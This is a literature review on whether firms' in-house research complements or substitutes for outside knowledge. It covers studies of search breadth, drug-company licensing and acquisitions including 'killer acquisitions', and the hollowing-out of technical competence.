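| Study | In-house research | Outside knowledge | How more in-house research changes the return to outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassiman and Veugelers | Any or none | Any purchase or none | Raises it |
| Lokshin and colleagues | Amount spent | Amount of contract research | Raises it |
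| Hagedoorn and Wang | Amount spent | Any research alliance or acquisition | Lowers it, then raises it |
| Berchicci | R&D capacity | Share of R&D done outside | Lowers the best outside share |
| Lopes Bento and Simeth | Research as a share of R&D | Number of important sources, mostly informal | Lowers it |

The Belgian and Spanish results are the easiest to reconcile. The Belgian study compares firms that have in-house R&D with firms that have none, while every firm in the Spanish study has some. Having some R&D could therefore matter more than how much of it is research. Spanish firms with a higher research share also do less development for the same amount of R&D, so they may have fewer people who can turn outside ideas into products.

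Losing developers cannot be the whole explanation, because then more spending on development should have increased the gain from outside sources. When Lopes Bento and Simeth looked at spending on research and spending on development separately, research still reduced the gain, and development neither raised nor lowered it.

The form of outside knowledge probably matters as well. A firm that commissions research can ask for what it lacks and agree on who may use the results, which should limit both overlap and leakage. Informal conversations offer less control. The Spanish data give this some support. In a model that included both formal partnerships and informal search, in-house research significantly reduced the gain only from informal search. The estimate for partnerships was also negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so in-house research may also reduce the gain from partnerships,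 but to a lesser degree.

The drug-company result is harder to compare with the other study's because the firms differ so much in size. Hagedoorn and Wang call in-house spending low when it is below $886 million, whereas the average Spanish firm in the other study had 226 employees, so a laboratory that is small in the first sample could be enormous in the second. The break-even points therefore cannot be applied across industries, and firms with "low" research in two studies may be at quite different points on the same curve.

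Some disagreement comes from different definitions of substitution. Watkins and Paff (2009), as reviewed by Hagedoorn and Wang, found that in-house R&D and outside basic research were substitutes when taxes changed their relative prices. This is substitution in the price-theory sense, meaning that firms use more of one when the other becomes more expensive, so the result doesn't show whether having a laboratory makes outside research more productive.

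Results can also depend on how long researchers wait to measure them. In *Overcoming the false dichotomy between internal R&D and external knowledge acquisition*, Denicolai, Ramirez and Tidd studied 325 listed European companies from 2008 to 2012. Outside knowledge took less time to absorb and use, but in-house knowledge brought higher returns in the longer term. Buying technology may therefore look like a good replacement for in-house research in the first year or two but a worse one later, especially if the firm loses technical competence in the meantime.

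The measure of performance weakens this finding. Denicolai and colleagues measured performance by the growth of knowledge that companies had generated themselves and recorded in their accounts, including patents, software and capitalised development costs. In-house R&D spending can enter those accounts directly as an asset, so some of its long-term advantage may come from accounting. The measure also leaves out unwritten knowledge, which firms often need to use outside technology well.

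### Conditions that favour each outcome

None of these studies assigned research strategies to firms at random, so "moderate" is the highest grade in this list.

| Condition | Favours | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has some in-house R&D instead of none, and pays for outside technology | Complements | Moderate: Belgian and Dutch studies agree, but the Belgian one has few firms without research and the Dutch one depends on its formula |
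| The firm's R&D is mostly research, and it learns from outsiders informally | Substitutes | Moderate: a large Spanish sample and several measures of performance, but only one country |
| The partners carry out a project jointly | Complements | Limited: Schmiedeberg's German survey found this for cooperation but not clearly for contract research |
| The outside technology comes as finished equipment | No clear complementarity, so replacement is easier | Limited: one German study of performance, and Cassiman and Veugelers' result survived adding equipment |
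| A drug company has a very large research budget | Complements | Limited: few companies spent enough |
| A drug company has a middle-sized research budget | Substitutes | Limited: the direction is consistent across methods, but the size of any loss is not |
| Patents give little protection in the industry | Substitutes | Weak: the comparison of industries supports it, but the comparison of firms does not |
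| Most of the R&D budget already goes outside | Lower returns to moving more of it outside | Limited for the decline, and no direct evidence that the two are substitutes |
| Many suppliers could do a well-defined project | Substitutes for that project | Limited: Pisano's study supports it, but only for choices about individual projects |
| The firm needs results soon | Substitutes in the short term | Weak: one study, with a measure based on company accounts |

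## How many outside sources can a firm use before the returns fall?

The best-known estimate comes from *Open for Innovation* (Laursen and Salter, 2006), a study of British manufacturers that put the most productive number at about 11 kinds of outside source, with heavy use of about three. Later work mostly agrees that each extra source adds less than the one before. The evidence that extra sources eventually do harm is much weaker, and some of it may be an artifact of the curve researchers chose to fit.

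### Search breadth and search depth

Laursen and Salter studied 2,707 manufacturing firms from the UK's 2001 innovation survey. The survey listed 16 outside sources and asked firms to rate their use of each in their innovation activities as none, low, medium or high. Search breadth is the number of sources a firm used at all, and search depth is the number it used to a high degree.

| Source | Firms using it | Firms using it to a high degree |
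|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 68% | 15% |
| Clients or customers | 66% | 16% |
| Health and safety standards | 63% | 12% |
| Environmental standards | 61% | 11% |
| Fairs and exhibitions | 58% | 7% |
| Technical standards | 57% | 11% |
| Competitors | 54% | 6% |
| Technical press and databases | 53% | 4% |
| Trade associations | 48% | 3% |
| Conferences and meetings | 42% | 2% |
| Consultants | 38% | 3% |
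| Universities | 27% | 2% |
| Commercial laboratories | 27% | 2% |
| Other public bodies | 24% | 1% |
| Government research organisations | 18% | 1% |
| Private research institutes | 18% | 1% |

The average firm used 7.2 sources, but only about one of them to a high degree. These counts give every source equal weight, and a firm that works with ten universities scores the same as a firm that works with one. The three kinds of standards make up a quarter of average breadth and over a third of average depth, although a firm may follow health and safety rules only because the law requires it.

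Laursen and Salter measured performance by the share of sales from products that were new to the world (2.8% on average), new to the firm (4.9%) or significantly improved (4.7%). About 85% of the firms sold nothing that was new to the world, so the data on how much such products sold come from only 400 firms.

### Where the curve peaks

Let x be the number of sources. Laursen and Salter assumed that performance changes with x according to

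bx − cx²

The slope of this curve is b − 2cx, which falls steadily from b to zero at x = b/2c. The curve peaks there, and each further source hurts. For products new to the world, b was 0.549 and c was 0.024 for breadth, so the peak is at 0.549/0.048, or 11.4 sources. For depth, b was 0.370 and c was 0.057, which puts the peak at 3.2 sources.

| Type of product | Peak for breadth | Peak for depth |
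|---|---|---|
| New to the world | 11.4 | 3.2 |
| New to the firm | 11.4 | 3.3 |
| Significantly improved | 12.0 | No significant effect |

The coefficients refer to the logarithm of the sales share (plus one), so they are not percentage points, but we can use them to compare the benefit of each added source. An eighth source adds about a third as much as the first, and a twelfth adds nothing. A firm using all 16 sources should do about as well as a firm using seven.

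The peak for depth depends on what counts as deep. When Laursen and Salter also counted sources that firms used to a medium degree, the estimated peak rose from 3.2 sources to 6.5. When they counted how many of the survey's eight kinds of formal partner a firm had, the peak was about six. Three is therefore not a general limit on how many close relationships a firm can manage.

Breadth had a larger effect on sales of improved products, and depth had a larger effect on sales of products new to the world. Laursen and Salter suggest that when a technology is young, only a few users, suppliers or universities understand it, so a firm has to learn a lot from each. As the technology matures, more people know something useful about it, and a firm can pick up small improvements from many of them.

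### Why might more sources do harm?

Leiponen and Helfat (2010), in *Innovation objectives, knowledge sources, and the benefits of breadth*, argue that because innovation is risky, a firm can improve its odds by drawing on many sources at once. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of supplying the idea a firm needs, whatever the others supply. The chance of getting the idea is then 67% with five sources, 89% with ten and 97% with 16. Each added source raises the chance by less than the one before, but none lowers it. Returns would turn negative only if using more sources also had drawbacks for the firm.

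Laursen and Salter call searching beyond this point "over-search" and take three explanations for it from a 1997 paper by Kenneth Koput. A firm may have too many ideas to manage and choose between. Ideas may arrive at the wrong time or in the wrong part of the firm. When there are very many ideas, few get the attention they need to become products.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how limited attention can produce the curve. A management team has 100 days a year for outside ideas, and keeping up with each source takes 5 of them. The number of ideas is proportional to the number of sources, x, and what the firm gets out of each idea is proportional to the days left for working on it. The total is then proportional to

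x(100 − 5x) = 100x − 5x²

Returns peak at ten sources, when contacts take up half the team's time. A larger team could handle more sources, as could one that had learned to spend fewer days on each. Bad timing would not make returns fall unless someone had to spend time sorting through the ideas, because the firm could otherwise ignore those it had no use for.

### Does in-house research help a firm search widely?

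Laursen and Salter expected firms that spent more on R&D to gain more from outside sources, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts. They found the opposite. In their estimates, raising R&D by 1% of sales improves performance by

0.299 − 0.016(breadth) − 0.015(depth)

This comes to 0.30 for a firm with no outside sources, 0.17 for one with average breadth and depth, and about zero for one that uses all 16 sources, three of them intensively. By symmetry, outside sources are worth less to a firm that does more R&D. The best breadth is about 11.7 sources for a firm that spends nothing on R&D and 9.9 for one that spends 5% of its sales. Most firms' R&D spending was closer to zero, since the average was only 0.6% of sales.

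Laursen and Salter interpret the negative signs as substitution and suggest two causes. One is the "not invented here" syndrome, in which a long-established research team comes to believe it already has all the important knowledge in its field and rejects outside ideas. The other is that in-house and outside ideas compete for managers' attention. The survey did not measure either cause, and the overlap and leakage proposed in the Spanish study of informal search would explain the result equally well.

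The logarithm may also have affected the result, because two activities can look like substitutes when sales are in logarithms and still be complements in sales themselves. Converting the estimates back to sales suggests that, for a firm with average R&D and depth, R&D and breadth are complements until the firm uses about nine sources. However, Laursen and Salter report that their key estimates keep the same signs and significance without the logarithm, so the logarithm is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

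### Does performance really fall after the peak?

A significant squared term shows that the curve bends, but not that it turns down. Laursen and Salter acknowledge this and checked for a downturn by estimating performance separately for firms with different numbers of sources.

| Outside sources | Performance compared with firms using 9–14 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3.79 |
| 1–4 | −0.60 (not significant) |
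| 5–8 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| 15–16 | +0.17 (not significant) |

Performance never falls in this table, but a quadratic fitted to these figures, with equal weight on each number of sources from 0 to 16, peaks at about 11. A quadratic is symmetrical, so one that rises steeply and then flattens has to come down again. The published turning point could therefore appear even if no firm used too many sources.

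The table does not rule out a fall either. The quadratic implies that firms with 15 or 16 sources should do about 0.3 worse than those with 9 to 14, which is less than the last estimate's standard error of 0.35. Laursen and Salter conclude that returns to breadth decrease but do not become negative. For depth, they found negative returns only among firms that used nine or more sources intensively, and only at the 10% significance level. Such firms must be rare, since the average number of sources used intensively is one.

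The largest difference in the table is between firms with no sources and all the others. The survey asked about sources for innovation, so a firm that was not trying to innovate probably reported none, and it would have had no new products to sell. The steep start of the curve may therefore partly reflect whether firms were trying to innovate.

Firms also report both their sources and their sales figures themselves, on the same questionnaire. A manager who likes to think of the company as innovative might overstate both, which would make breadth look more useful than it is. *Winning combinations* (Criscuolo, Laursen and colleagues, 2018) reduces this problem by taking firms' sources from a 2005 survey and their innovations from a 2007 one. But the survey did not define what it meant to "use" a source, and the researchers could not check the answers against other records.

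### Have other studies found the same curve?

Mooi, Wathne and Kayande (2016), in *Openness and Innovation Performance Revisited*, found an inverted U in data on Australian businesses from 2006 to 2010. They counted how many of five purposes each business had alliances for, including joint research, joint buying and joint marketing. For new goods and services, they estimated the peak at 2.7 purposes. But the average business had alliances for only 0.2, so very few can have been beyond the peak. The count also includes joint buying, which may not bring in much knowledge.

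The largest replication, *Knowledge sources, innovation objectives, and their impact on innovation performance* (Srinivasan, Choo and colleagues, 2021), repeated Leiponen and Helfat's study on 884 Finnish firms and on two samples of 36,480 and 24,326 firms from other European countries. It confirmed that firms with more sources innovate more, and found at best slight evidence of diminishing returns. Firms with more than eight sources were slightly less able to introduce new products, but their revenue from new products showed no such decline.

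Srinivasan and colleagues also found that extra sources helped less when a firm pursued more objectives at once, such as entering new markets while cutting costs. This fits the attention explanation, because every objective also takes up managers' time. It suggests that the best number of sources depends on what else managers have to do.

Patent evidence does not depend on managers' answers. In *More knowledge, better innovation?*, Wang, Yin and colleagues studied 59,798 US pharmaceutical patents from 1975 to 2014 and found a concave relationship, one whose slope falls. They analysed individuals, whose attention is probably more limited than a company's.

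### Do firms learn to handle more sources?

*Openness and innovation performance* (Vahter, Love and Roper, 2013) compares small manufacturing plants (fewer than 50 employees) with larger ones, using survey data from Ireland and Northern Ireland for 1994 to 2008. Every three years, plants reported whether they had worked on innovation with any of eight kinds of partner, such as customers, universities or competitors. Researchers can follow the same plants over time in these data.

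Small plants gained more than larger ones from their first few kinds of partner, but their returns turned negative after four or five. Vahter and colleagues report an inverted U for larger plants too, but their coefficients put its peak at 9.7 kinds of partner, and the survey listed only eight. Larger plants' returns therefore diminished without turning negative. The earlier peak for small plants fits the attention model, since they have fewer managers. Small plants may gain more at first because they have fewer ideas of their own.

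Few plants had enough kinds of partner for a good test of where returns begin to fall. Small plants averaged 0.8 kinds of partner and larger ones 1.6, and only 21% of small plants had three or more. The estimates could also reflect unobserved differences between plants, such as better management at those with more partners.

Love, Roper and Vahter (2013), in *Learning from Openness*, dealt with this by comparing each plant with itself at different times. They used 1,064 observations from plants that had answered the same survey at least three times. Each additional kind of partner still raised the share of sales from new or improved products by about 3 percentage points, but the squared term was not significant, so the inverted U disappeared. Perhaps it had reflected differences between plants, or the number of kinds of partner changed too little within each plant to reveal it.

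Love and colleagues then tested whether experience made partners more valuable. Experience seemed to help only plants that had worked with at least five kinds of partner in one of the two previous surveys. For these plants, having three kinds of partner instead of none raised the share of sales from new or improved products by about 22 points, compared with 7 for other plants. Managers may have learned which partners to choose or how to work with them.

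There are several reasons to doubt this result. In any one survey, at most 9% of plants had five or more kinds of partner. The researchers tried every threshold from one to six, which gave them several chances to find an effect. The difference was not significant when they measured the value of sales instead of the share. They also found no significant interaction between the number of current partners and the number in the previous survey. They take this to mean that earlier partners had no direct effect, but learning should have produced a positive interaction unless it starts only after a plant has had many partners.

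The experienced plants also showed some sign of an inverted U, peaking between four and six kinds of partner. If experience raised the limit, inexperienced plants should have peaked earlier, but they showed no peak, possibly because so few of them had many partners.

These studies still contain little about what happens when a firm adds or drops sources. In *Knowledge sourcing strategy and radical innovative performance*, Ganotakis, Yeung and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research for treating a firm's sources as fixed, even though they change over time.

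### Which sources, and with what in-house knowledge?

A count of sources cannot show whether a firm would do better with different sources instead of fewer. Criscuolo and colleagues studied 6,792 British firms and compared combinations of five kinds of source, including the firm's internal knowledge. They treated a source as important if the firm rated it of at least medium importance. The table gives the estimated change in a firm's chance of introducing a new product, relative to firms with no important sources.

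| Outside sources | Without internal knowledge (points) | With internal knowledge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.8 |
| Customers | +1.0 | +6.1 |
| Customers and suppliers | −2.0 | +6.9 |
| Customers, suppliers and competitors | +2.7 | +8.8 |
| All four, including universities | +8.9 | +8.2 |

Among firms that relied on internal knowledge, those using all four outside sources did about as well as those using three, so there is little sign that they searched too widely. The highest estimate, 22.6 points, was for firms that combined internal knowledge with customers and universities. Only 22 firms used this combination, which is too few to recommend it to others.

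Competitors may be a special case because a firm's knowledge could leak to them. In *The paradox of openness*, Laursen and Salter (2014) found a concave relationship between how strongly a firm protects its innovations and how many outside sources and partners it uses. The association weakened as protection became stronger. This pattern was clearer for formal partners than for informal search, with partial evidence that it was weaker among firms that did not deal with competitors. Concern about leakage may therefore limit the number of partners a firm takes on before managers' attention does.

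The figures from Criscuolo and colleagues can also be used for a rough four-payoff test. For customers, suppliers and competitors together, the result is 8.8 − 2.7 − 0.8 + 0 = 5.3 points, which suggests complementarity between internal and outside knowledge. The result is 4.3 points for customers alone and 8.1 for customers with suppliers. For all four outside sources it is −0.8 − 0.7 = −1.5, but only 34 firms used all four without internal knowledge. The individual estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive, and the pattern did not clearly hold for new processes.

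This differs from the substitution that Laursen and Salter found between R&D spending and search. As in the Belgian and Spanish studies, having some in-house knowledge may matter more than having a lot. The survey's "internal sources" could also be a firm's marketing staff or senior managers, so that knowledge need not come from a laboratory.

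## Do drug companies that buy outside research need strong laboratories of their own?

In 2010 the bank Morgan Stanley argued that drug companies should stop doing research and adopt a "search and development" model, in which they would license all their drug candidates from outside and only develop them (Ceccagnoli, Higgins and Palermo, 2014, *Behind the Scenes*). GlaxoSmithKline had already moved partway towards this model in 2009, when it ended its neuroscience programme to free up money for outside projects. It wanted such projects to make up half of its R&D budget.

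This plan is much more attractive if a licence is worth as much to a company without researchers as to one with them. The evidence gives that assumption some support on average, because in-house R&D and licences appear to be neither complements nor substitutes. But companies differ considerably, and buyers seem to do better when they already know something about what they are buying.

### Why drug companies are a good test

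Researchers can follow a drug project even after it changes owners. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) used Pharmaprojects, a commercial database that records each project's milestones whoever owns it. For example, Domantis began an antibody project, Dom-0800, in 2005, and the database continued to track it after GlaxoSmithKline bought Domantis in 2006. New drugs have to pass three phases of trials in people, so progress is largely comparable across companies. The database also classifies each drug by the disease it treats and how it works, so researchers can tell whether a drug that a company buys would compete with one of its own.

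The records are incomplete, though, because companies seldom announce that they have given up on a drug. They reported ending only 14% of the projects in the study, although earlier research implies that more than 80% of drugs fail. Researchers therefore have to treat a lack of activity as a sign that work has stopped.

Many drug projects end up with a company that did not start them. Of 16,015 projects begun between 1989 and 2010, 22% came from a company that another company later bought. The share was 40% for projects begun by 1995, whose companies had more time to attract a buyer. These figures leave out licences and include drugs that failed, so they only roughly show how many of the drugs on sale came from outside the companies selling them.

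### What happens in the average company

Ceccagnoli and colleagues studied 94 companies developing drugs between 1997 and 2005, 85% of them in North America. They measured outside research by what a company paid for licences, both on signing and when a drug reached agreed milestones. They counted the rest of its R&D spending as in-house R&D. They kept a running total of each, which they reduced by 15% a year because knowledge goes out of date. They measured output by the number of drugs a company had in development or approved, giving more weight to drugs closer to approval.

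They related output to the two kinds of spending with a translog function and calculated the cross-partial derivative, which is positive if the two are complements. Their preferred method also instrumented for the spending with variables such as market size and the number of competitors.

Six versions of the test gave estimates between −0.010 and 0.001 for a company with average characteristics. All were less than 1.5 standard errors from zero, so Ceccagnoli and colleagues conclude that in-house R&D and licences are neither complements nor substitutes on average.

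This is not strong evidence that the true figure is zero. In the preferred version, the instruments predicted licence spending poorly, with an F-statistic of 3.0, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. That version also covers only 72 of the companies.

It is also not a clean test of whether a company needs a research laboratory, because the figure for in-house R&D includes clinical trials, even those run by outside contractors. A company that followed the search-and-development model would still have to pay for clinical trials.

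Ceccagnoli and colleagues add that counting drugs may miss some complementarity. If a company's scientists help it choose fewer but more valuable projects, as Arora and Gambardella argued about early biotechnology deals, the benefit would appear in profits rather than the number of drugs.

### Which companies gained more from doing both

An average of about zero could mean that the two activities are complements in some companies and substitutes in others. Ceccagnoli and colleagues therefore compared companies in the lowest and highest quarters for three characteristics. They measured scientific ability, their main indicator of absorptive capacity, by the number of scientific papers a company had published. They measured licensing experience by the total licence payments it had made to date.

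The last characteristic was economies of scope, which here means that a company can use the same knowledge for several diseases. Topamax, for instance, was first approved for epilepsy, and doctors later used it for obesity and nerve pain. The measure of scope was the number of therapeutic areas in which a company had drugs in development.

The table gives the average cross-partial derivative from the preferred method. The last column shows whether two simpler methods, which did not use instruments, also gave a higher figure in the top quarter.

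| Characteristic | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter | Simpler methods that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.000 | 0.018 | Neither |
| Therapeutic areas | −0.008 | 0.001 | Both |
| Licensing experience | −0.138 | −0.026 | One |

The figure is higher in the top quarter for all three characteristics, but it is clearly positive, indicating that in-house R&D and licences are complements, only for the companies with the most papers. For experienced licensees it is still negative, so the two are substitutes, though weaker ones than for beginners.

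The result for papers matters most for whether a company needs its own scientists, but it is also the least secure. Both simpler methods gave the opposite result, with less complementarity in companies that published more. The instruments may have corrected a real bias in those methods, but the preferred estimates for the two groups are based on only 20 and 19 companies. The count of papers may also be unreliable. AstraZeneca is listed among the companies with the fewest papers, which is odd for such a large research company. It was formed by a merger in 1999, so the count may have missed its predecessors' papers.

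Ceccagnoli and colleagues report that the result also held when they measured absorptive capacity by patents. They do not report the same for the stock of in-house R&D, so what a company's researchers know may matter more than how much it spends on R&D. However, Hagedoorn and Wang found complementarity only among the drug companies that spent the most on R&D.

The result for therapeutic areas is the most consistent. It suggests that a company gets more out of a licence if it has several areas in which to use the knowledge. A company could have that advantage without being especially good at discovering drugs.

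### How researchers work together

Grigoriou and Rothaermel (2016), in *Organizing for Knowledge Generation*, followed 106 established drug companies from 1974 to 1998, while they were learning biotechnology, and used patents to work out which of more than 267,000 inventors had collaborated. They tested whether the pattern of collaboration inside a company affected how much it gained from research alliances with universities and biotechnology firms. They measured the gain by the company's own biotechnology patents, which averaged about 25 a year.

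One of their measures is the average number of steps between two inventors. If Ann has shared a patent with Ben, and Ben with Cara, Ann and Cara are two steps apart. Grigoriou and Rothaermel take long paths as a sign that a company's inventors work in many different areas, which gives them more ideas to combine. They also count collaborative ties per patent, which they take as a sign of how much coordination each invention needs.

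Their coefficients imply roughly the following changes in a company's biotechnology patents when its alliances increase by about two a year (one standard deviation).

| Measure of the inventor network | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between inventors | +10% | +5% | 0% |
| Ties per patent | +10% | +3% | −4% |

Grigoriou and Rothaermel describe both patterns as substitution, but the two have different implications for how good a company's laboratory needs to be. Companies with longer paths obtained more biotechnology patents overall, so by this measure stronger laboratories gained less from alliances. Companies with more ties per patent obtained fewer, so by that measure weaker laboratories gained less. A laboratory with plenty of ideas may need a partner's ideas less, while one that takes a lot of effort to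 produce anything may have no time for a partner.

Two other measures are harder to interpret. Companies whose inventors formed tight clusters had fewer patents, although Grigoriou and Rothaermel expected these companies to be good at combining ideas. Companies with more ties per inventor had more patents, although the researchers expected a large number of ties to be a burden. For takeovers, most of the interactions disappeared when the model included all the measures.

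The study is also about learning a new field, which is only one reason to buy research. A company may license a drug and sell it successfully without ever obtaining a patent of its own from the work.

### Companies that buy because they are short of drugs

Higgins and Rodriguez (2006), in *The outsourcing of R&D through acquisitions in the pharmaceutical industry*, found that drug companies were more likely to buy another company for its research when their own research productivity was falling. They studied 160 acquisitions between 1994 and 2001, using a "Desperation Index" to measure how well each company's own research was doing. The finding suggests that companies may use takeovers to make up for a weak laboratory.

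Under the adoption approach, this would count as evidence for substitution, because companies bought more when their own research produced less. But a company can run short of drugs even if its scientists are good. Its patents may expire, or several promising drugs may fail in the same year. *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries* (Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson, 2004) found that large companies merged in response to gaps in their pipelines and to the excess capacity they expected when patents ran out, while small companies mostly merged to escape financial trouble. A company with too few drugs to occupy its sales staff and factories has a good reason to buy, however able its researchers are.

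The purchases in Higgins and Rodriguez's sample earned the buyers' shareholders significant positive returns on average. Returns were higher for buyers that had access to information about the target's R&D before the deal, and for those in a stronger negotiating position.

A desperate company may therefore be the least likely to get a good deal, because a seller who knows that the company's best-selling drug is about to lose its patent can demand a higher price. If so, a company that waits until its laboratory has failed before it starts buying would pay more.

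The finding about information supports a limited version of complementarity. Knowing the target's research helps, but the buyer could have learned about it without doing similar research, by working with the target first or paying for access to its data. The buyer would still need people who could understand that research, though Higgins and Rodriguez's result does not show how many, or whether they had to do research themselves. Shareholder returns also reflect what investors expect from a deal, which may differ from how the drugs turn out.

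### Do companies sell their worst drugs?

A company that develops its own drugs usually knows more about them than a buyer does, so it could keep the best and license out the rest. Economists call this a "lemons" problem, after the slang for a bad used car. It is one of the main reasons a buyer might need its own scientists.

Suppose half of all compounds are good, with a 40% chance of success, and half are poor, with a 10% chance. A success is worth $400 million to the buyer, so a good compound is worth $160 million to it and a poor one $40 million. If the buyer can't tell them apart, it will pay at most the average, $100 million, and whether it gets a good compound or a poor one will depend on the seller.

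| Seller | Value of a good compound to the seller | Value of a poor compound to the seller | What it sells | Success rate after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can run its own trials | $120 million | $30 million | Poor compounds only | 10% |
| Cannot afford trials | $80 million | $20 million | Both | 25% |

A seller that can run its own trials keeps its good compounds, because they are worth more to it than the $100 million a buyer would offer. A start-up that cannot afford trials sells everything, so its compounds are no worse than average. The buyer's own scientists are therefore most useful when the seller can run its own trials. If they could recognise a good compound, the buyer could offer $140 million for it, and both sides would gain.

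Studies summarised by Ceccagnoli and colleagues disagree about whether licensed drug compounds are worse than those developed in-house. Pisano (1997) found signs of a lemons problem, in which companies tend to license out their weaker compounds. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005) found that drugs developed in an alliance tended to succeed more often. Guedj (2005) reported that alliance projects were 21% more likely to move from Phase I to Phase II trials, but that jointly developed drugs did worse than in-house ones in later trials and at approval.

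Arora and co-authors (2009) found that compounds licensed before human trials were as likely to succeed as the seller's own. This comparison is the most useful for detecting lemons because it shows whether a company sells worse drugs than it keeps. Ceccagnoli and colleagues also cite the study as showing that licensed compounds succeed more often than in-house ones, but they may be referring to a different comparison.

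Some of the disagreement probably comes from timing. A drug licensed after Phase I has already passed a test, so it should succeed more often than a new in-house compound, even if the seller has kept its best drugs. Guedj's results also suggest that if partners are too willing to move a drug into Phase II, alliances will look successful early on and worse later, when the weak drugs fail.

To find out whether buyers need strong laboratories, researchers would have to compare licensed drugs at the same stage of development in companies with strong and weak laboratories. Even a reliable average for all licensed drugs would not settle the question, because the drugs could do well either because sellers offer good ones or because buyers' scientists reject bad ones.

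### When the buyer already has a similar drug

Cunningham and colleagues found that after a takeover, drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's own were 23.4% less likely to show any development in a given year than projects whose buyers had nothing similar, a difference of about 4 percentage points. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. This result is surprising if a buyer's own research makes a purchase more valuable, because the buyer should then be especially good at developing drugs similar to those it already has.

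Their explanation is that some companies buy a rival drug to stop its development. Suppose a start-up's drug would earn $300 million and cost $100 million to develop, so it is worth $200 million to the start-up. But $250 million of those earnings would come from sales lost by a drug that an established company already sells. If that company bought the project and finished it, it would spend $100 million to add $50 million to its earnings, so it would do better to drop the project. It would also lose $250 million if the start-up launched the drug. It can therefore pay the start-up between $200 million and $250 million, abandon the drug, and be better off than if the start-up had launched it.

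Questcor seems to have bought the rights to a drug to keep it from competing with its own. The company had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, but did not develop it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, argued that Questcor had removed a threat to its monopoly.

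A more innocent explanation resembles the argument that good screening leads to fewer deals. Economists Incorporated's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry* points out that a company with a similar drug may realise sooner that a project will fail. If so, it might stop more projects early and still bring just as many drugs to market. Its own research would then make the purchase more valuable by sparing the company expensive trials.

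Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the effect arose because buyers kept only the best of a target's projects. That cannot explain it, because the effect was larger, at about 12 percentage points, when the target had only one drug. However, the test does not rule out that an expert buyer can judge a single drug better.

The fall in development was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were 36.3% less likely to show development than other acquired projects. In markets with more competition, there was no significant difference. Development also fell more when the buyer's own patent had a long time left to run, although this result comes from a fairly small sample. These patterns fit better with buyers protecting profitable drugs than with buyers using their expertise to reject bad ones. Expertise should help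 a buyer recognise a bad drug in any market, while the wish to protect a profitable one is strongest when there is little competition and the patent is still young.

Deals for overlapping drugs also tended to fall just below the value at which companies had to notify the Federal Trade Commission, while other deals showed no such pattern. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions". The number of drugs a buyer develops is therefore an imperfect measure of what its laboratory can do, because a company may have the knowledge to finish a drug and choose not to.

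The study also suggests that a company may not be able to repair its laboratory by buying another one. Only 22% of the inventors at acquired companies went on to work for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive than before. After dropping an acquired project, buyers did not use chemically similar compounds in their later projects or cite the dropped project's patents more often. Much of the knowledge a buyer hoped to gain may therefore be lost when the inventors leave.

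### Can a company close its laboratories and buy everything?

Large drug companies have relied heavily on takeovers to fill their pipelines. According to *The moderating role of absorptive capacity and the differential effects of acquisitions*, 32 large companies in 1990 had merged into 12 by 2013.

Recent evidence on how takeovers affect innovation is more favourable than the work on killer acquisitions. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (2025), from an economic consultancy, found a large positive association between acquisitions and drug launches. This may be because buyers have resources that their targets lack. The study cites theoretical work by Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino (2022), who argue that a large company may have the managers, market access and capital to finish a project that would otherwise never reach the market.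 It also cites research on European takeovers, which found that buyers eased their targets' shortage of money, especially when the targets were small.

A company could keep these advantages after closing its research laboratories, so they fit the search-and-development model quite well. They also resemble what Lilly brought to Genentech's insulin. But companies choose which drugs to buy, and a drug close to approval is more likely to attract a buyer. The association in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* could therefore partly reflect good choices, which may depend on the scientists that a company closing its laboratories would dismiss.

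Outside research may also make a company's own laboratory more productive. An article by Ceccagnoli and others cites a 2008 finding by Ceccagnoli and Higgins that large drug companies that both licensed and acquired technology tended to get more from additional in-house research. This finding supports using a mixture of sources, and gives companies that buy a lot of research a reason to keep doing some of their own.

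*The Organization of Innovation* (Jungbauer, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021, revised January 2025) found that companies outsourced less R&D in a class of drugs where they already owned a patented product. A company may want more control over a new drug that could take sales from its existing one. Its own laboratory would then help it steer research as well as understand research done elsewhere.

*Mind the Gaps* argues that companies decide both how to obtain each drug and how to keep their whole pipeline full, because inventions are so uncertain. Licensing may look cheaper than in-house research for every project, but a company that always licensed would end up without the researchers who had helped it judge earlier projects.

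None of these studies shows what would happen if a company gave up in-house R&D entirely. Every company in Ceccagnoli and colleagues' sample had some, with a running total of at least about $0.5 million. Their average result describes the effect of doing a little more or a little less R&D. It is a poor guide to the effect of closing the laboratory, because the first few researchers, who can read a rival's data and recognise a bad compound, may be worth far more to a buyer than the next hundred.

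## What happens to firms that outsource research and lose their own technical competence?

A drug company that closed its laboratories might keep a few scientists to judge what it buys, but after ten years without doing research of their own, they might no longer judge well. The hollowing-out argument warns that firms can lose their technical competence in this way when they outsource research. Some industrial history fits the argument, but few measurements test it directly. The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from patent work. Studies of contract research find harm only at levels of outsourcing that few firms reach.

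### How competence could drain away

Suppose a pump maker contracts out its research on corrosion because a specialist laboratory can do it better. Nothing goes wrong for a year or two, since the pump maker's own researchers wrote the specification and can tell whether the results make sense. But they have less to work on, so some of them leave and the firm doesn't replace them. Those who stay can follow the contractor's reports, but they miss what it learned from failed experiments. When a new alloy appears, nobody at the firm knows what to ask for or whether a bid is realistic. The contractor can then charge more or take less care. Bringing the work back would mean building a team from nothing, so the firm outsources the next project too.

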